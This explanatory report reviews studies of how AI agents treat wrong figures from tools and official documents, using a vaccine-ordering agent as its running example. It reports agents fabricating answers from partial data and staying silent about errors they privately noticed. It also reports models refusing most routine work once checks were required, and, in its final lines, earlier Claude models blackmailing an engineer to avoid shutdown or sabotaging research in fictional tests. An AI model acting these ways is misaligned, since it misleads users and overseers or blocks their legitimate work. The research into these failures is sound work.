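Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is clear. If someone asks what the bulletin says, the answer is 4,120, even if that number is doubtful. If someone asks how many people fell ill, the bulletin is only evidence, and the agent should say how much it trusts that evidence. Many requests, such as "How many cases were there last week?", could mean either, and Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that small differences in wording could decide which answer the user gets.

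A model can avoid choosing between the document and its own knowledge by reporting the figure as published and flagging it. The vaccine agent could write, "The ministry's bulletin gives 4,120 new cases, about ten times the usual number. I have not confirmed this figure." This gives readers the published number and warns those who want to know how many people are ill that it may be wrong. For most written answers, this seems clearly better than repeating or correcting the figure without comment.

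Flagging can also cause alert fatigue. If a model flags every figure that is higher than its training data would suggest, almost every report on Nvidia will carry a warning. The model should therefore state what the figure conflicts with. For example, "more than eight times any count in the last 104 bulletins" is based on current records. If the figure is only higher than the model expected, the model may just be old, and the agent should look for newer figures before it says anything.

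An agent can't include a warning in its answer if the program reading it accepts only a single number, so the program's designer has to provide another field for the warning or let the agent stop. Even an agent that can flag a figure has to decide what to order. The models that were warned about absurd trial evidence still tended to follow it, and the vaccine agent could likewise note that 4,120 looks wrong and then buy vaccine for 4,120 people.

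## What do AI agents do when a tool or file gives them a wrong figure?

In most of the experiments described so far, a model received a document and answered a question about it. The vaccine agent instead fetches the bulletin, works out a quantity and places an order. It has several chances to catch a wrong case count, but a mistake it misses at the start carries through to the purchase. Most tests of agents on multi-step jobs like this date from 2026.

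### Fault injection

To test an agent by fault injection, an experimenter secretly alters what a tool or file returns to it. For the vaccine agent, the experimenter could put a program between the agent and the ministry's website. The program would pass on the bulletin unchanged in some runs and change 412 to 4,120 in others. The experimenter knows the true figure, so they can easily mark the resulting order as right or wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that holds every tool response constant except one, so that a developer can trace a change in the agent's behaviour to that response.

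Long before there were agents, engineers injected faults into ordinary computer systems to see whether the systems would recover (Kraishan, 2026, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*). With an agent, an experimenter can also check whether it noticed the fault, because it writes about what it is doing. Comparing behavior with and without a fault takes many runs, because results vary even when nothing is wrong. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time.

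An open failure comes with an error message, such as "page not found" or "server timed out". In a silent failure, the tool reports success but returns a wrong value in the expected format. A misprint in the bulletin is a silent failure because the page loads normally and the number is in its usual place.

Real tools often fail silently. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports that 11 of 15 public research databases answered at least one request containing a small mistake as if nothing were wrong. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, which is 691 times the correct number.

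### Open and silent failures compared

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a test that compares the two kinds of failure. Each of its 400 tasks requires at least five calls to simulated tools for things like travel, shopping and finance. In one example, a customer whose account is in euros asks for Apple's share price, so the agent has to look up the price and convert it to euros.

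Each task ran once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. The fault was either open or silent, and it either disappeared when the agent called the tool again or persisted. When a fault persisted, the agent had to use another tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem. The table shows how many tasks three of the nine models completed when a second call would have fixed the fault.

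| Model | No fault | Open fault | Silent fault | Silent fault, agent warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 6% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 68% | 12% | 26% |

Calling the tool again worked for both kinds of fault, so a harder repair can't explain Gemini's fall from 60% to 7%. Gemini either didn't detect the silent faults or detected them and continued anyway.

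The silent faults were fairly obvious. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write them and told it that common sense should be enough to detect each one. The guidelines they gave it suggested negative prices, a confirmed booking with no booking number, and Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing.

The agents' standard instructions may have made matters worse. They required every fact to come from a tool call and forbade the agent to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge. An agent could still call the tool again under these rules, but nothing encouraged it to doubt a result. The warned agents' instructions said that tools may fail, and told the agent to consider whether each value was reasonable and to stop if a step proved impossible. Gemini's rise to 43% shows that it could detect many of these faults when told to look for them. Even with the warning, it completed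 far fewer tasks than it did without faults, and when silent faults persisted, its success rose only from 9% to 34%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in fault-free success but only 5 points in recovery. This is weak evidence about size, because the models came from four developers who trained them differently. Two versions of Qwen3.5 allow a fairer comparison. Under the standard instructions, the version with 397 billion parameters did half a point better on fault-free tasks than the one with 35 billion, and was almost exactly as good at recovery. Changing the instructions can also improve recovery. A few extra lines raised Gemini's success with silent faults by 36 points.

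### Half the data, taken for all of it

A negative price is easier to question than a believable total. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how agents handle less obvious faults. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files, databases and a local web server, so a locked file produces a real operating system error. Four agents attempted 30 tasks under nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs. Every task had another route to the right answer.

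Kaynar and colleagues sorted the final answers into correct answers, fabrications and honest failures. A fabrication was any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, whether the agent had invented it or calculated it correctly from bad data. In an honest failure, the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
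| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Haiku was right almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. When the agent failed, a city using Haiku would get a wrong number about half the time, and a city using DeepSeek would get one about one time in six.

Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned only part of the data, or changed the numbers, while reporting success. They did so in 38% of runs with this fault, compared with 15% when the system refused access to a file. The true rate for damaged data is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's reply contained nothing that the fault could alter.

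In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, and a reader could not have told from the answer that half the data was missing.

Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on them. Their results did not support another explanation they had considered, that agents fabricate under pressure after many failed attempts. Agents fabricated in only 7% of runs in which they repeated a failing call three or more times, compared with 21% of runs in which they repeated it once or not at all. When the data came back incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

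A further experiment kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when they got misleading partial data, 20% when they got an empty result and 16% when the tool said the data were unavailable. So agents are more likely to fabricate when they have something believable to work with. But across the main experiment, the kind of fault accounted for only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model for about 4%.

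### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to catch fabrications. Once an error had appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each of the agent's steps and could send it up to five corrections. The monitor also checked the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

1. It extracted the main values from the answer and looked for them in everything the tools had returned.
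2. If the answer contained no value to check, it asked the agent to restate its result.
3. If the task called for a sum, an average or a count, it recalculated this from the rows the agent had retrieved. It did so before rejecting any answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. If the answer was still standing, a language model judged whether it addressed the question the user had asked.

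An agent whose answer failed the check could revise it once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version of the check only asked a language model whether each answer was a fabrication, and it rejected 46 wrong answers but also 39 correct ones.

The monitor did little about silent ingestion. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. In more than two thirds of those runs the monitor never acted, because it responded only to error messages and there were none. Recalculating the revenue would not have helped either, since the retrieved rows did add up to $32,000. The vaccine agent's order would pass a similar check, since 4,120 is the figure in the bulletin.

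Telling the agents never to fabricate similarly reduced overall fabrication, to 13.7%, but didn't reduce it when the data were partial, because an agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete has no reason to think it is fabricating. Stopping the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, which suggests that they catch some faults while reasoning.

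### Compulsory and optional checks

If agents rarely question a result unprompted, a designer can either require a check or offer one. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31 mathematical problems. A hidden program replaced one tool result with a wrong value. In one problem, the tool gave 156/5 for an integral whose value is 104/3.

Some agents had no checking procedure. Others had to review their work when they submitted an answer, after receiving a message asking whether their reasoning, tool use and answer were correct. The rest could choose to consult a fresh copy of the model, which saw the problem but not their reasoning, or to run a check using a different mathematical method. The table shows how often the final answer was right despite the wrong tool result.

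| Checking | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory second look | 100% | 100% |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

When no results were altered, both models answered every graded problem correctly, even with no checking procedure. The optional checks helped little because agents seldom used them. Agents consulted the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and ran the other check in 19 of 55, though they sometimes checked in other ways. Counting every kind of check, agents required to take a second look checked the result in 91% of trials, compared with 69% and 75% for those with the optional tools.

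Agents that checked by any method got the right answer in 126 of 128 trials. With the optional tools, those that didn't check were right in 12 of 31. Checking may not have caused the whole difference, because agents may check mainly when an error is easy to see. In one trial, Sonnet worked out that 84 × 86 + 16 is 7,240 but still accepted the tool's answer that dividing this by 19 leaves no remainder, when it leaves 1. Sonnet could have used the fresh reviewer in that trial but didn't.

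There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect score for the compulsory second look. The problems were easy enough for the models to solve without tools, so a second look could reveal the error at once. The fault also disappeared on retry. In 11 of the 55 trials with a compulsory second look, the agent repeated the same call, possibly without suspecting an error, and received the true value. The vaccine agent can't work out the number of cases by reasoning alone, and if it opens the bulletin again, it will find the same 4,120.

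With the required look, each model challenged a correct tool result in only one of 31 trials (3.2%), and still gave the right answer. With so few trials, the true rate could be several times higher. Even 3.2% would be a burden in routine work, where nearly all figures are correct.

### Noticing, checking and recovering

The three tests required different responses to a wrong value. In ToolMaze, calling the tool again was enough to recover from half of the silent faults. In RetryRealistic, a repeat call returned damaged data again, so the agent had to find another source. In *When Tools Lie*, the agent could do the arithmetic itself. None of the tests separately measured whether the agent had noticed the problem.

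Kraishan tested this in 1,920 trials with six older models. Another model read what the agent wrote after the faulty result and judged whether the agent had treated it as a problem, so an agent that noticed something but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. Agents reported a problem in 91% of trials with an error message and 59% of trials with a silently altered value. They also reported one in 27% of trials where the call had worked properly, so they probably flagged some of the altered values by chance.

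Agents that noticed a fault recovered, meaning they ended in the same state as a fault-free run, about as often as agents that didn't (55.6% and 55.7%). Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but differences between the models explained part of this gap. Kraishan's measure compares the final state of files and accounts, so it could count an agent as recovered even if the agent repeated a wrong figure to the user, which is the harm that matters most here.

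Other experiments suggest that many agents suspect a wrong value and report it anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of searches, calculations and summaries by other models. When a reasoning version of Qwen3 gave the user a wrong calculation result, its private reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and the correct value in 64%, but it warned the user in only 7%. Across 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search or calculation result included a warning.

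Dip and colleagues tested what would make agents act on such doubts. Their agents had to count records in a catalogue that sometimes ignored part of the request. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74% of faulty runs, and in 70% when the software running the tools warned them that a count had failed a test. When the agents could also answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the software withheld the failed count, the rate fell to 1.7%.

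Permission alone had almost no effect, because without the test the agents had no evidence that anything was wrong. The test used simple arithmetic, such as checking that the tumour samples that passed quality control and those that didn't added up to the total number of tumour samples. Withholding the count prevented wrong answers but rarely produced right ones, and in 96% of faulty runs the agents gave no count.

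Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, also found that agents need an acceptable way to report failure. Their tools returned unusable results, such as "[REDACTED]" in place of a bank balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash never answered dishonestly under the main set of instructions when the tool reported an error, but when the tool reported success, up to 45% of answers were dishonest, depending on what it returned. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and a redacted balance is much easier to recognise as useless than a misprinted case count.

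So agents seem to mishandle silent faults partly because they don't notice them, and at least as much because of what they do when they have doubts. When Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, they noticed no more silent faults than before. The compulsory second look may have worked better than this general reminder because it came as a separate message that the agent had to answer, or just because the problems were easier to check.

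### Results on newer models

Developers have already replaced most of the models in the three main tests, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was already old when Kaynar and colleagues tested it.

Dip and colleagues also gave their counting tasks to three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI has since replaced too. Sol reported a wrong count in 89% of faulty runs, Terra in 62% and Luna in 59%. When the catalogue worked, Sol was the most accurate of the three and Luna the least, so the more accurate models in this small group were also misled more often. The catalogue returned only a number, and an agent would have had to send further queries to discover that it was wrong, so these rates don't show that the models overlooked something odd.

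When the GPT-5.6 models had to run the arithmetic test themselves, they gave wrong counts in 4.5% of faulty runs. But their accuracy in fault-free runs fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. Requiring a check can therefore do far more harm than the 3.2% false distrust in *When Tools Lie*. When the software ran the test and withheld counts that failed, the models gave wrong answers in 0.5% of faulty runs and were right in 98% of the others.

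Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on web searches with altered results. All four repeated the false result about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time.

### Are tool faults like errors in official documents?

Like a misprint in the bulletin, an altered tool result gives the agent a wrong value through a channel that normally works. *SSCBench* (2026) examines whether fault-injection tests measure what they are meant to measure. Three differences between the two kinds of error seem to matter most for official documents.

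Whether agents trust a tool more than a document may depend on what the tool provides. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user and as a background document. The models accepted 40% of the wrong calculations when these came from a tool that runs code, but only 2% from the user and 4% from a document. The models had no such tool in the last two cases, which may explain part of the gap. With false web search results, the models accepted the content most often when it came from a document, at 83% compared with 75% for the tool. A case count is more like a search result than a calculation, because the agent can't work it out for itself. Tests that use arithmetic may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent treats a ministry's figures.

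Official figures also have an authority that most of these tools lacked. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Reuters or Reddit, the models accepted 72% of them under either label. That suggests the source's name matters little to an agent, although Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred government tables when two sources disagreed. Nobody in these tests attributed a false figure to a health ministry.

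The difference most relevant to 4,120 is the size of the error. Many of the injected values were believable, while an implausible figure gives the agent a reason for doubt. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such doubt helps only somewhat. The models accepted 36% of wrong calculations when the error was at most a factor of two, and 25% when it was between a factor of two and about a hundred, which includes errors caused by an extra zero. Half of the altered numbers also had the wrong sign, which made them easier to catch. In the web searches, models accepted 68% of false answers that were once true or easy to confuse with the truth, and 37% of those that were invented or implausible.

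However, all of the injected values were false, and the correct results in the tests were ordinary ones, such as a week with 412 cases. Like RADAR's planted outliers, the tests can't show whether an agent would accept a startling figure that is true.

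## How can this judgement be taught?

AI developers write down how they want a model to behave and then train it to behave that way. The written guidance offers fairly little help to an agent that has just read an implausible figure from an authoritative source. Training has taught models to weigh the harm an error would do against the trouble of asking, but there is much less evidence that it can teach them to judge whether a number is true.

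### Written guidance

In its October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to base their trust in a file or tool on where it came from. A file of instructions in a project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none. If a tool returns instructions, the model should ignore any that are irrelevant to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask about those that could do serious damage. Otherwise it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer". OpenAI wrote these rules for instructions, but an agent could also respond to a doubtful number by making a guess and reporting it. The vaccine agent could place the usual order and state at the top of its report that it assumed 4,120 was a misprint.

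To limit side effects, OpenAI prefers actions that the model can reverse itself. For example, when a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Reserving vaccine before buying it follows the same principle. OpenAI also counts the user's time and money as side effects, so checking a figure has side effects too. A model should also act as if its actions have real consequences even when it suspects a test. This is a sensible rule for any agent that might mistake a genuine bulletin for fiction.

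The advance agreement on spending and approvals also limits interruptions. In OpenAI's example, a model asked to book a trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for approval once before it starts booking. Every such agreement needs a time limit, after which the model stops until somebody renews it. If the model disagrees with a request, it should push back politely, like a conscientious employee, and respect the user's final decision. The head of purchasing could therefore hear the agent's doubts about 4,120 and still tell it to order the larger quantity.

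OpenAI's rules on autonomy, side effects and untrusted data don't cover how far a figure must be from the expected range before a model should doubt it, or what to do about a wrong number that isn't part of an attack. OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. According to the release notes, the December 2025 revision mostly concerned teenage users, and the August 2026 revision added the guidance on false premises and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

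Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's January 2026 constitution for Claude replaced a simple list of principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. A spokesperson said that models have to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". This approach makes sense for implausible figures, since no list could cover them all. But broad principles can conflict. Askell and colleagues want Claude to raise concerns early but also to avoid unnecessary questions, so the agent still has to work out how sure it must be before it can proceed without asking the head of purchasing.

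### How sure do models want to be?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how sure eight models had to be before they would act without asking. Each model predicted real, recorded decisions, such as whether hotel guests cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person preferred. It then either let its prediction stand or passed the decision to a person.

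The researchers wanted to separate a model's caution from its opinion of its own ability, so they told it how reliable its prediction was likely to be. A typical hint was that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received loans. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% |
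| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% comes from extending a fitted line and implies that the model would escalate most decisions even if it knew it was always right. Size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5 mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 nano. A city that switched to another model from the same developer could get many more queries or hardly any.

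Nobody had told the models how bad an error or an escalation would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. Under the threshold rule, 53% suits a task in which an error is about twice as bad as a query, and 92% suits one in which it is about 12 times as bad. For the vaccine agent, a needless order is 300 times as bad as a query. If the agent could rely on getting a correct answer, it should ask before placing a large order unless it was 99.7% sure the order was needed.

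Most of the models also misjudged their own accuracy. To estimate this, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and looked at how often each model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B as if it were right 76% of the time, while the models' real average accuracies were between 75% and 80%. Of 304 combinations of model and condition, 201 showed overconfidence. GPT-5 mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% against a real 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments. (These estimates are rough. They assume that a model responds to its own belief just as it responds to a stated accuracy, and some models did not escalate steadily less as the stated accuracy rose.)

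Overconfidence has the same effect as a threshold that is too low. Suppose an error is four times as bad as a query, so the model should act only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. If it overestimates that chance by 10 points, it will act whenever the real chance is at least 65%. At 70%, acting is on average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as bad as asking.

### Teaching the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating. The table shows how often the models chose the option with the lower expected penalty, with and without extra reasoning.

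| Condition | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen hardly responded to the stated cost unless it could also reason at length. When it reasoned without being told the cost, its predictions were more accurate, but it escalated less and was no better at deciding when to escalate. GPT-5 mini gained 11 points from the stated cost alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting allows some reasoning.

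The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, training the existing model further on chosen examples. Each example included a worked answer that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of asking. If the hint gives an accuracy of 91% and an error costs 20 times as much as a query, acting has an expected cost of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 queries. Asking costs only one query, so the model should escalate.

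The training examples covered hotels, loans and toxic comments, with an error counted as 2 to 50 times as bad as a query. Afterwards the model made the right choice in at least 98.3% of tests on each of these subjects. It was also right in every test about films, a subject left out of the training.

These scores are weaker evidence of judgement than they seem. The hint contained the accuracy, and the researchers used that number to define the right choice, so the model only had to copy it, multiply and compare. Without the hint, the model made the right choice less often, about 84% of the time. It followed the same steps with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little harm when the penalty for an error was very small or very large, because most accuracies then lead to the same choice. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a query, the model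 was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The vaccine agent has to estimate for itself the probability that 4,120 reflects an outbreak. If it made up a probability of 0.01% instead of working out 4%, it would calculate, using correct arithmetic, an expected loss of $500 from ignoring the figure. Because a check costs $1,000 in staff time, the agent would then place the usual order without calling anyone.

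Worked answers could also teach an agent to estimate the probability. An example might give the bulletin, the ministry's past error rate and the frequency of outbreaks, and show how to combine them by Bayes' rule. The worked answer should be the calculated 4% chance of an outbreak, even if an outbreak did occur in that example. Labelling that single case "outbreak" would suggest to the agent that a count like 4,120 certainly reflects a real outbreak. Thousands of labelled outcomes would average out to the right probability, but few agencies have that many misprints to learn from.

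An agent with this training would still have to find the error rate and the frequency of outbreaks for itself. In the earlier vaccine example, changing those two inputs lowered the probability that the figure had an extra zero from 92% to 27%.

### Acting on invented data

A model can also judge a question correctly and then fail to act on that judgement. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models questions that nobody can answer, such as whether a share will close higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a client its best estimate as a probability, search the web for information up to that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

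Aggarwal counted every call as a commitment, regardless of the model's confidence. The models committed in 6.5% of cases when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of market indicators. When the panel belonged to a different asset, the rate was only 3.5%, so the panel's content had some effect on whether the models committed.

In another experiment, Aggarwal replaced numbers in the panel with the same asset's values from earlier dates. The new numbers were consistent with each other, and nothing looked out of place.

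| What the models saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Short panel with real numbers | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real numbers | 37.6% |
| Full panel with false indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every number false | 36.8% |

The models had no way to detect the false numbers, so this was not a failure to spot errors. But even the real indicators were almost useless for predicting prices, and the models still answered more often when they were given more of them. In Aggarwal's tests, they never committed to an answer with no indicators, but did so 50% of the time with seven.

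The averages combine very different results from individual models. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed in 4.2% of cases with the short panel, 62.5% with the real full panel and 70.8% with false indicators. Three other models nearly always committed, and four never did, although one of those four gave mostly unreadable answers.

The stated probabilities changed much less than the decisions. Their average distance from 50% grew only from 4.7 percentage points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel. The result is therefore less alarming than the word "commitment" implies, since a client who hears "54%" learns very little. If Aggarwal had counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%.

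The calls could still do harm if a program bought shares whenever a model's answer was above 50%. Excluding answers of exactly 50%, the models chose the right direction only 35.6% of the time. But there were only 40 cases and the models usually agreed with each other, so one period in which prices happened to reverse could explain much of that poor score.

Most models recognised the problem when asked. When told to classify each question before acting, they called the outcome unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and after doing so they committed in less than 1% of cases. This instruction reduced overall commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. The vaccine agent's designer could similarly have the agent write down, before it orders anything, whether the bulletin alone is enough to tell a misprint from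 an outbreak.

### Training on dice and timers

Aggarwal also tried to train the habit into a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, using 540 invented cases. Most were about dice, coins, jars and timers, and none was about shares, cryptocurrencies or weather. Half of the unanswerable cases included an impressive panel of useless indicators. Matching cases had a panel that did contain the answer, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

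The trained model never committed on the original 40 market questions. It also learned to separate answerable from unanswerable questions about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather. Across six training runs, Aggarwal found that the share of questions the model declined was 62 to 100 percentage points higher for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, depending on the run and the subject. Some of the training cases resembled the sports questions, but removing them hardly changed the results on sport.

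Every unanswerable question was about the future and every answerable one about the present, so a model could have scored perfectly just by declining any question that contained the word "will". Aggarwal therefore wrote questions that broke the pattern. Some were about the future but needed only simple arithmetic, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others were about things that had already happened but that nobody could know, such as the result of a die that someone has rolled and covered. The trained model declined all the questions about hidden results and none of those about clocks and calendars.

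The mix of training examples mattered a great deal. An earlier version of the model failed when a prompt both offered a search tool and showed an impressive panel, a combination in only 9% of its examples. Aggarwal raised that share to 25.5% and made the panels look more professional, and the next version did much better.

However, the vaccine agent would learn a partly unsuitable lesson from these cases. Aggarwal never treated a search as the right response, because no search can reveal a future price. But 4,120 people either fell ill last week or didn't, and calling a hospital can help the agent find out. An agent trained only on dice and share prices might decline to answer when it should check.

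### When the answer has to fit a form

The trained model did much worse when it had to answer on a fixed form with fields for a decision and a probability but no room for reasoning. On answerable questions, its accuracy fell from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8%, depending on the training run. On unanswerable ones, most versions still rarely committed to an answer, but they often made a pointless web search instead of declining. One version, trained without the sports cases, gave an answer and a probability for all 48 questions about cryptocurrencies and weather.

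The form also showed that the main versions were overconfident. On the answerable questions, they stated an average confidence of 84.0% but were right only 57.2% of the time. The worked answers they had imitated contained only two probabilities, 90% and 10%, and so gave no examples of moderate confidence. Teaching an agent to report a 27% chance of an outbreak would need training examples with numbers like that.

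Aggarwal concludes that the training works when the model has room to reason. This is plausible, but the form for the 40 market questions put its single line of reasoning after the decision, where it could hardly have helped. The model made no commitments on those questions. Aggarwal also used different questions with different forms, and acknowledges that their effects are hard to separate.

Ordering software often accepts only a quantity. A city might test its agent in conversation and find it sensibly cautious, only for the agent to lose that caution when it has to fill in the order form. The developer should train and test the agent on the real form and let it reason before it fills in the quantity.

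### Rewards that teach an agent always to ask, or never to

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Aggarwal also tried this method. It taught the model to decline in most runs but failed completely in others. Aggarwal cites two 2026 projects, Abstain-R1 and TruthRL, that train models to abstain by giving rewards that a program can verify. Abstain-R1 adds a clarification after the refusal, which is closer to what the vaccine agent needs than a bare refusal.

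A badly chosen reward can teach an agent to treat every figure the same way. Suppose a correct order earns 1 point, a wrong order loses 10 and a question earns nothing. Early in training, the agent can't yet tell good figures from bad ones. If 1% of the figures are wrong, always ordering earns an average of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 points, so the agent learns never to ask. If 20% are wrong, always ordering loses an average of 1.2 points, so the agent learns always to ask. Always asking becomes the better habit when more than about 9% of the figures are wrong. An agent that has stopped asking also gets no more experience of when a question would help.

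The way questions are scored can have the same effect. If questions carry no penalty and the person who answers them always knows the right quantity, an agent that asks every time earns full marks. If the scoring program checks only whether the agent placed an order, each question counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues, cited by Aggarwal, made a similar argument in 2025 that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

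Aggarwal's own scoring shows how easy this is to miss. Before training, Aggarwal chose a score, the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones, and set a target of 42. But 216 of the 288 test questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would be right 75% of the time and wrong 25%, for a score of 50. Aggarwal dropped the measure. A developer can catch such problems by first calculating the scores of an agent that always asks and one that never asks.

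One remedy is to score the agent by the losses it causes. Over 200 weeks, the probabilities used for the vaccine example imply about one surprising count and 0.4 large outbreaks on average. Placing the usual order every week, whatever the bulletin contains, would lose $2 million on average. Assuming, as before, that a check is always right, checking every bulletin would lose about $280,000, and checking only the surprising ones about $81,000. An agent scored this way would therefore do best by checking only the surprising bulletins.

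### Why training needs true surprises

Outbreaks are so rare in this example that an agent trained on 100 simulated weeks would have an 82% chance of never seeing one. An agent that never saw one would have no reason to check anything. The developer therefore has to add surprising figures, and the choice of figures determines what the agent learns.

If all the implausible figures in the training examples are errors, as in the fault-injection tests, the agent can score perfectly by rejecting every figure that looks strange. Such an agent would have rejected correct figures such as Ireland's growth in 2015 and NASA's ozone readings. Even a mixture of correct and incorrect examples may not be enough, since the one that Li and colleagues used also made Qwen3 8B reject more correct claims.

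Adding too many surprising but true figures to the training set causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer makes outbreaks 50 times as common as they really are, so that the agent sees enough of them, but leaves misprints at their natural rate. A count of 4,120 would then indicate a real outbreak 68% of the time instead of 4%. The agent would learn to order for an outbreak at once, since doing so is worthwhile when the probability of an outbreak is above about 60%.

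A developer could avoid this by stating the rates in each example and varying them, much as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the cost of an error. The agent would then have to use the stated rates instead of learning a fixed set from the training data. After training, someone would have to supply realistic rates for the ministry's bulletin.

The examples should also be designed so that an agent can't choose the right action from the headline figure alone. Three bulletins might each report 4,120 cases. In the first, the regional counts add up to 412 and hospital admissions are normal. In the second, the regional counts add up to 4,120 and the wards are full. In the third, a footnote explains that the ministry now counts suspected cases. Only the second bulletin calls for more vaccine. A fourth should report 412 cases when the regional counts add up to 4,120, because an agent trained only on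 alarming figures may not learn to check reassuring ones.

Famous surprising figures make poor training material because a model can accept them from memory. For example, it has probably read about Ireland's 26% growth many times. Invented bulletins avoid this problem, as do real figures published after the model's training cutoff.

### Does the training carry over?

No set of examples can cover every document an agent will read. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far training carries over to new situations, though for a very different kind of behaviour. In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged research.

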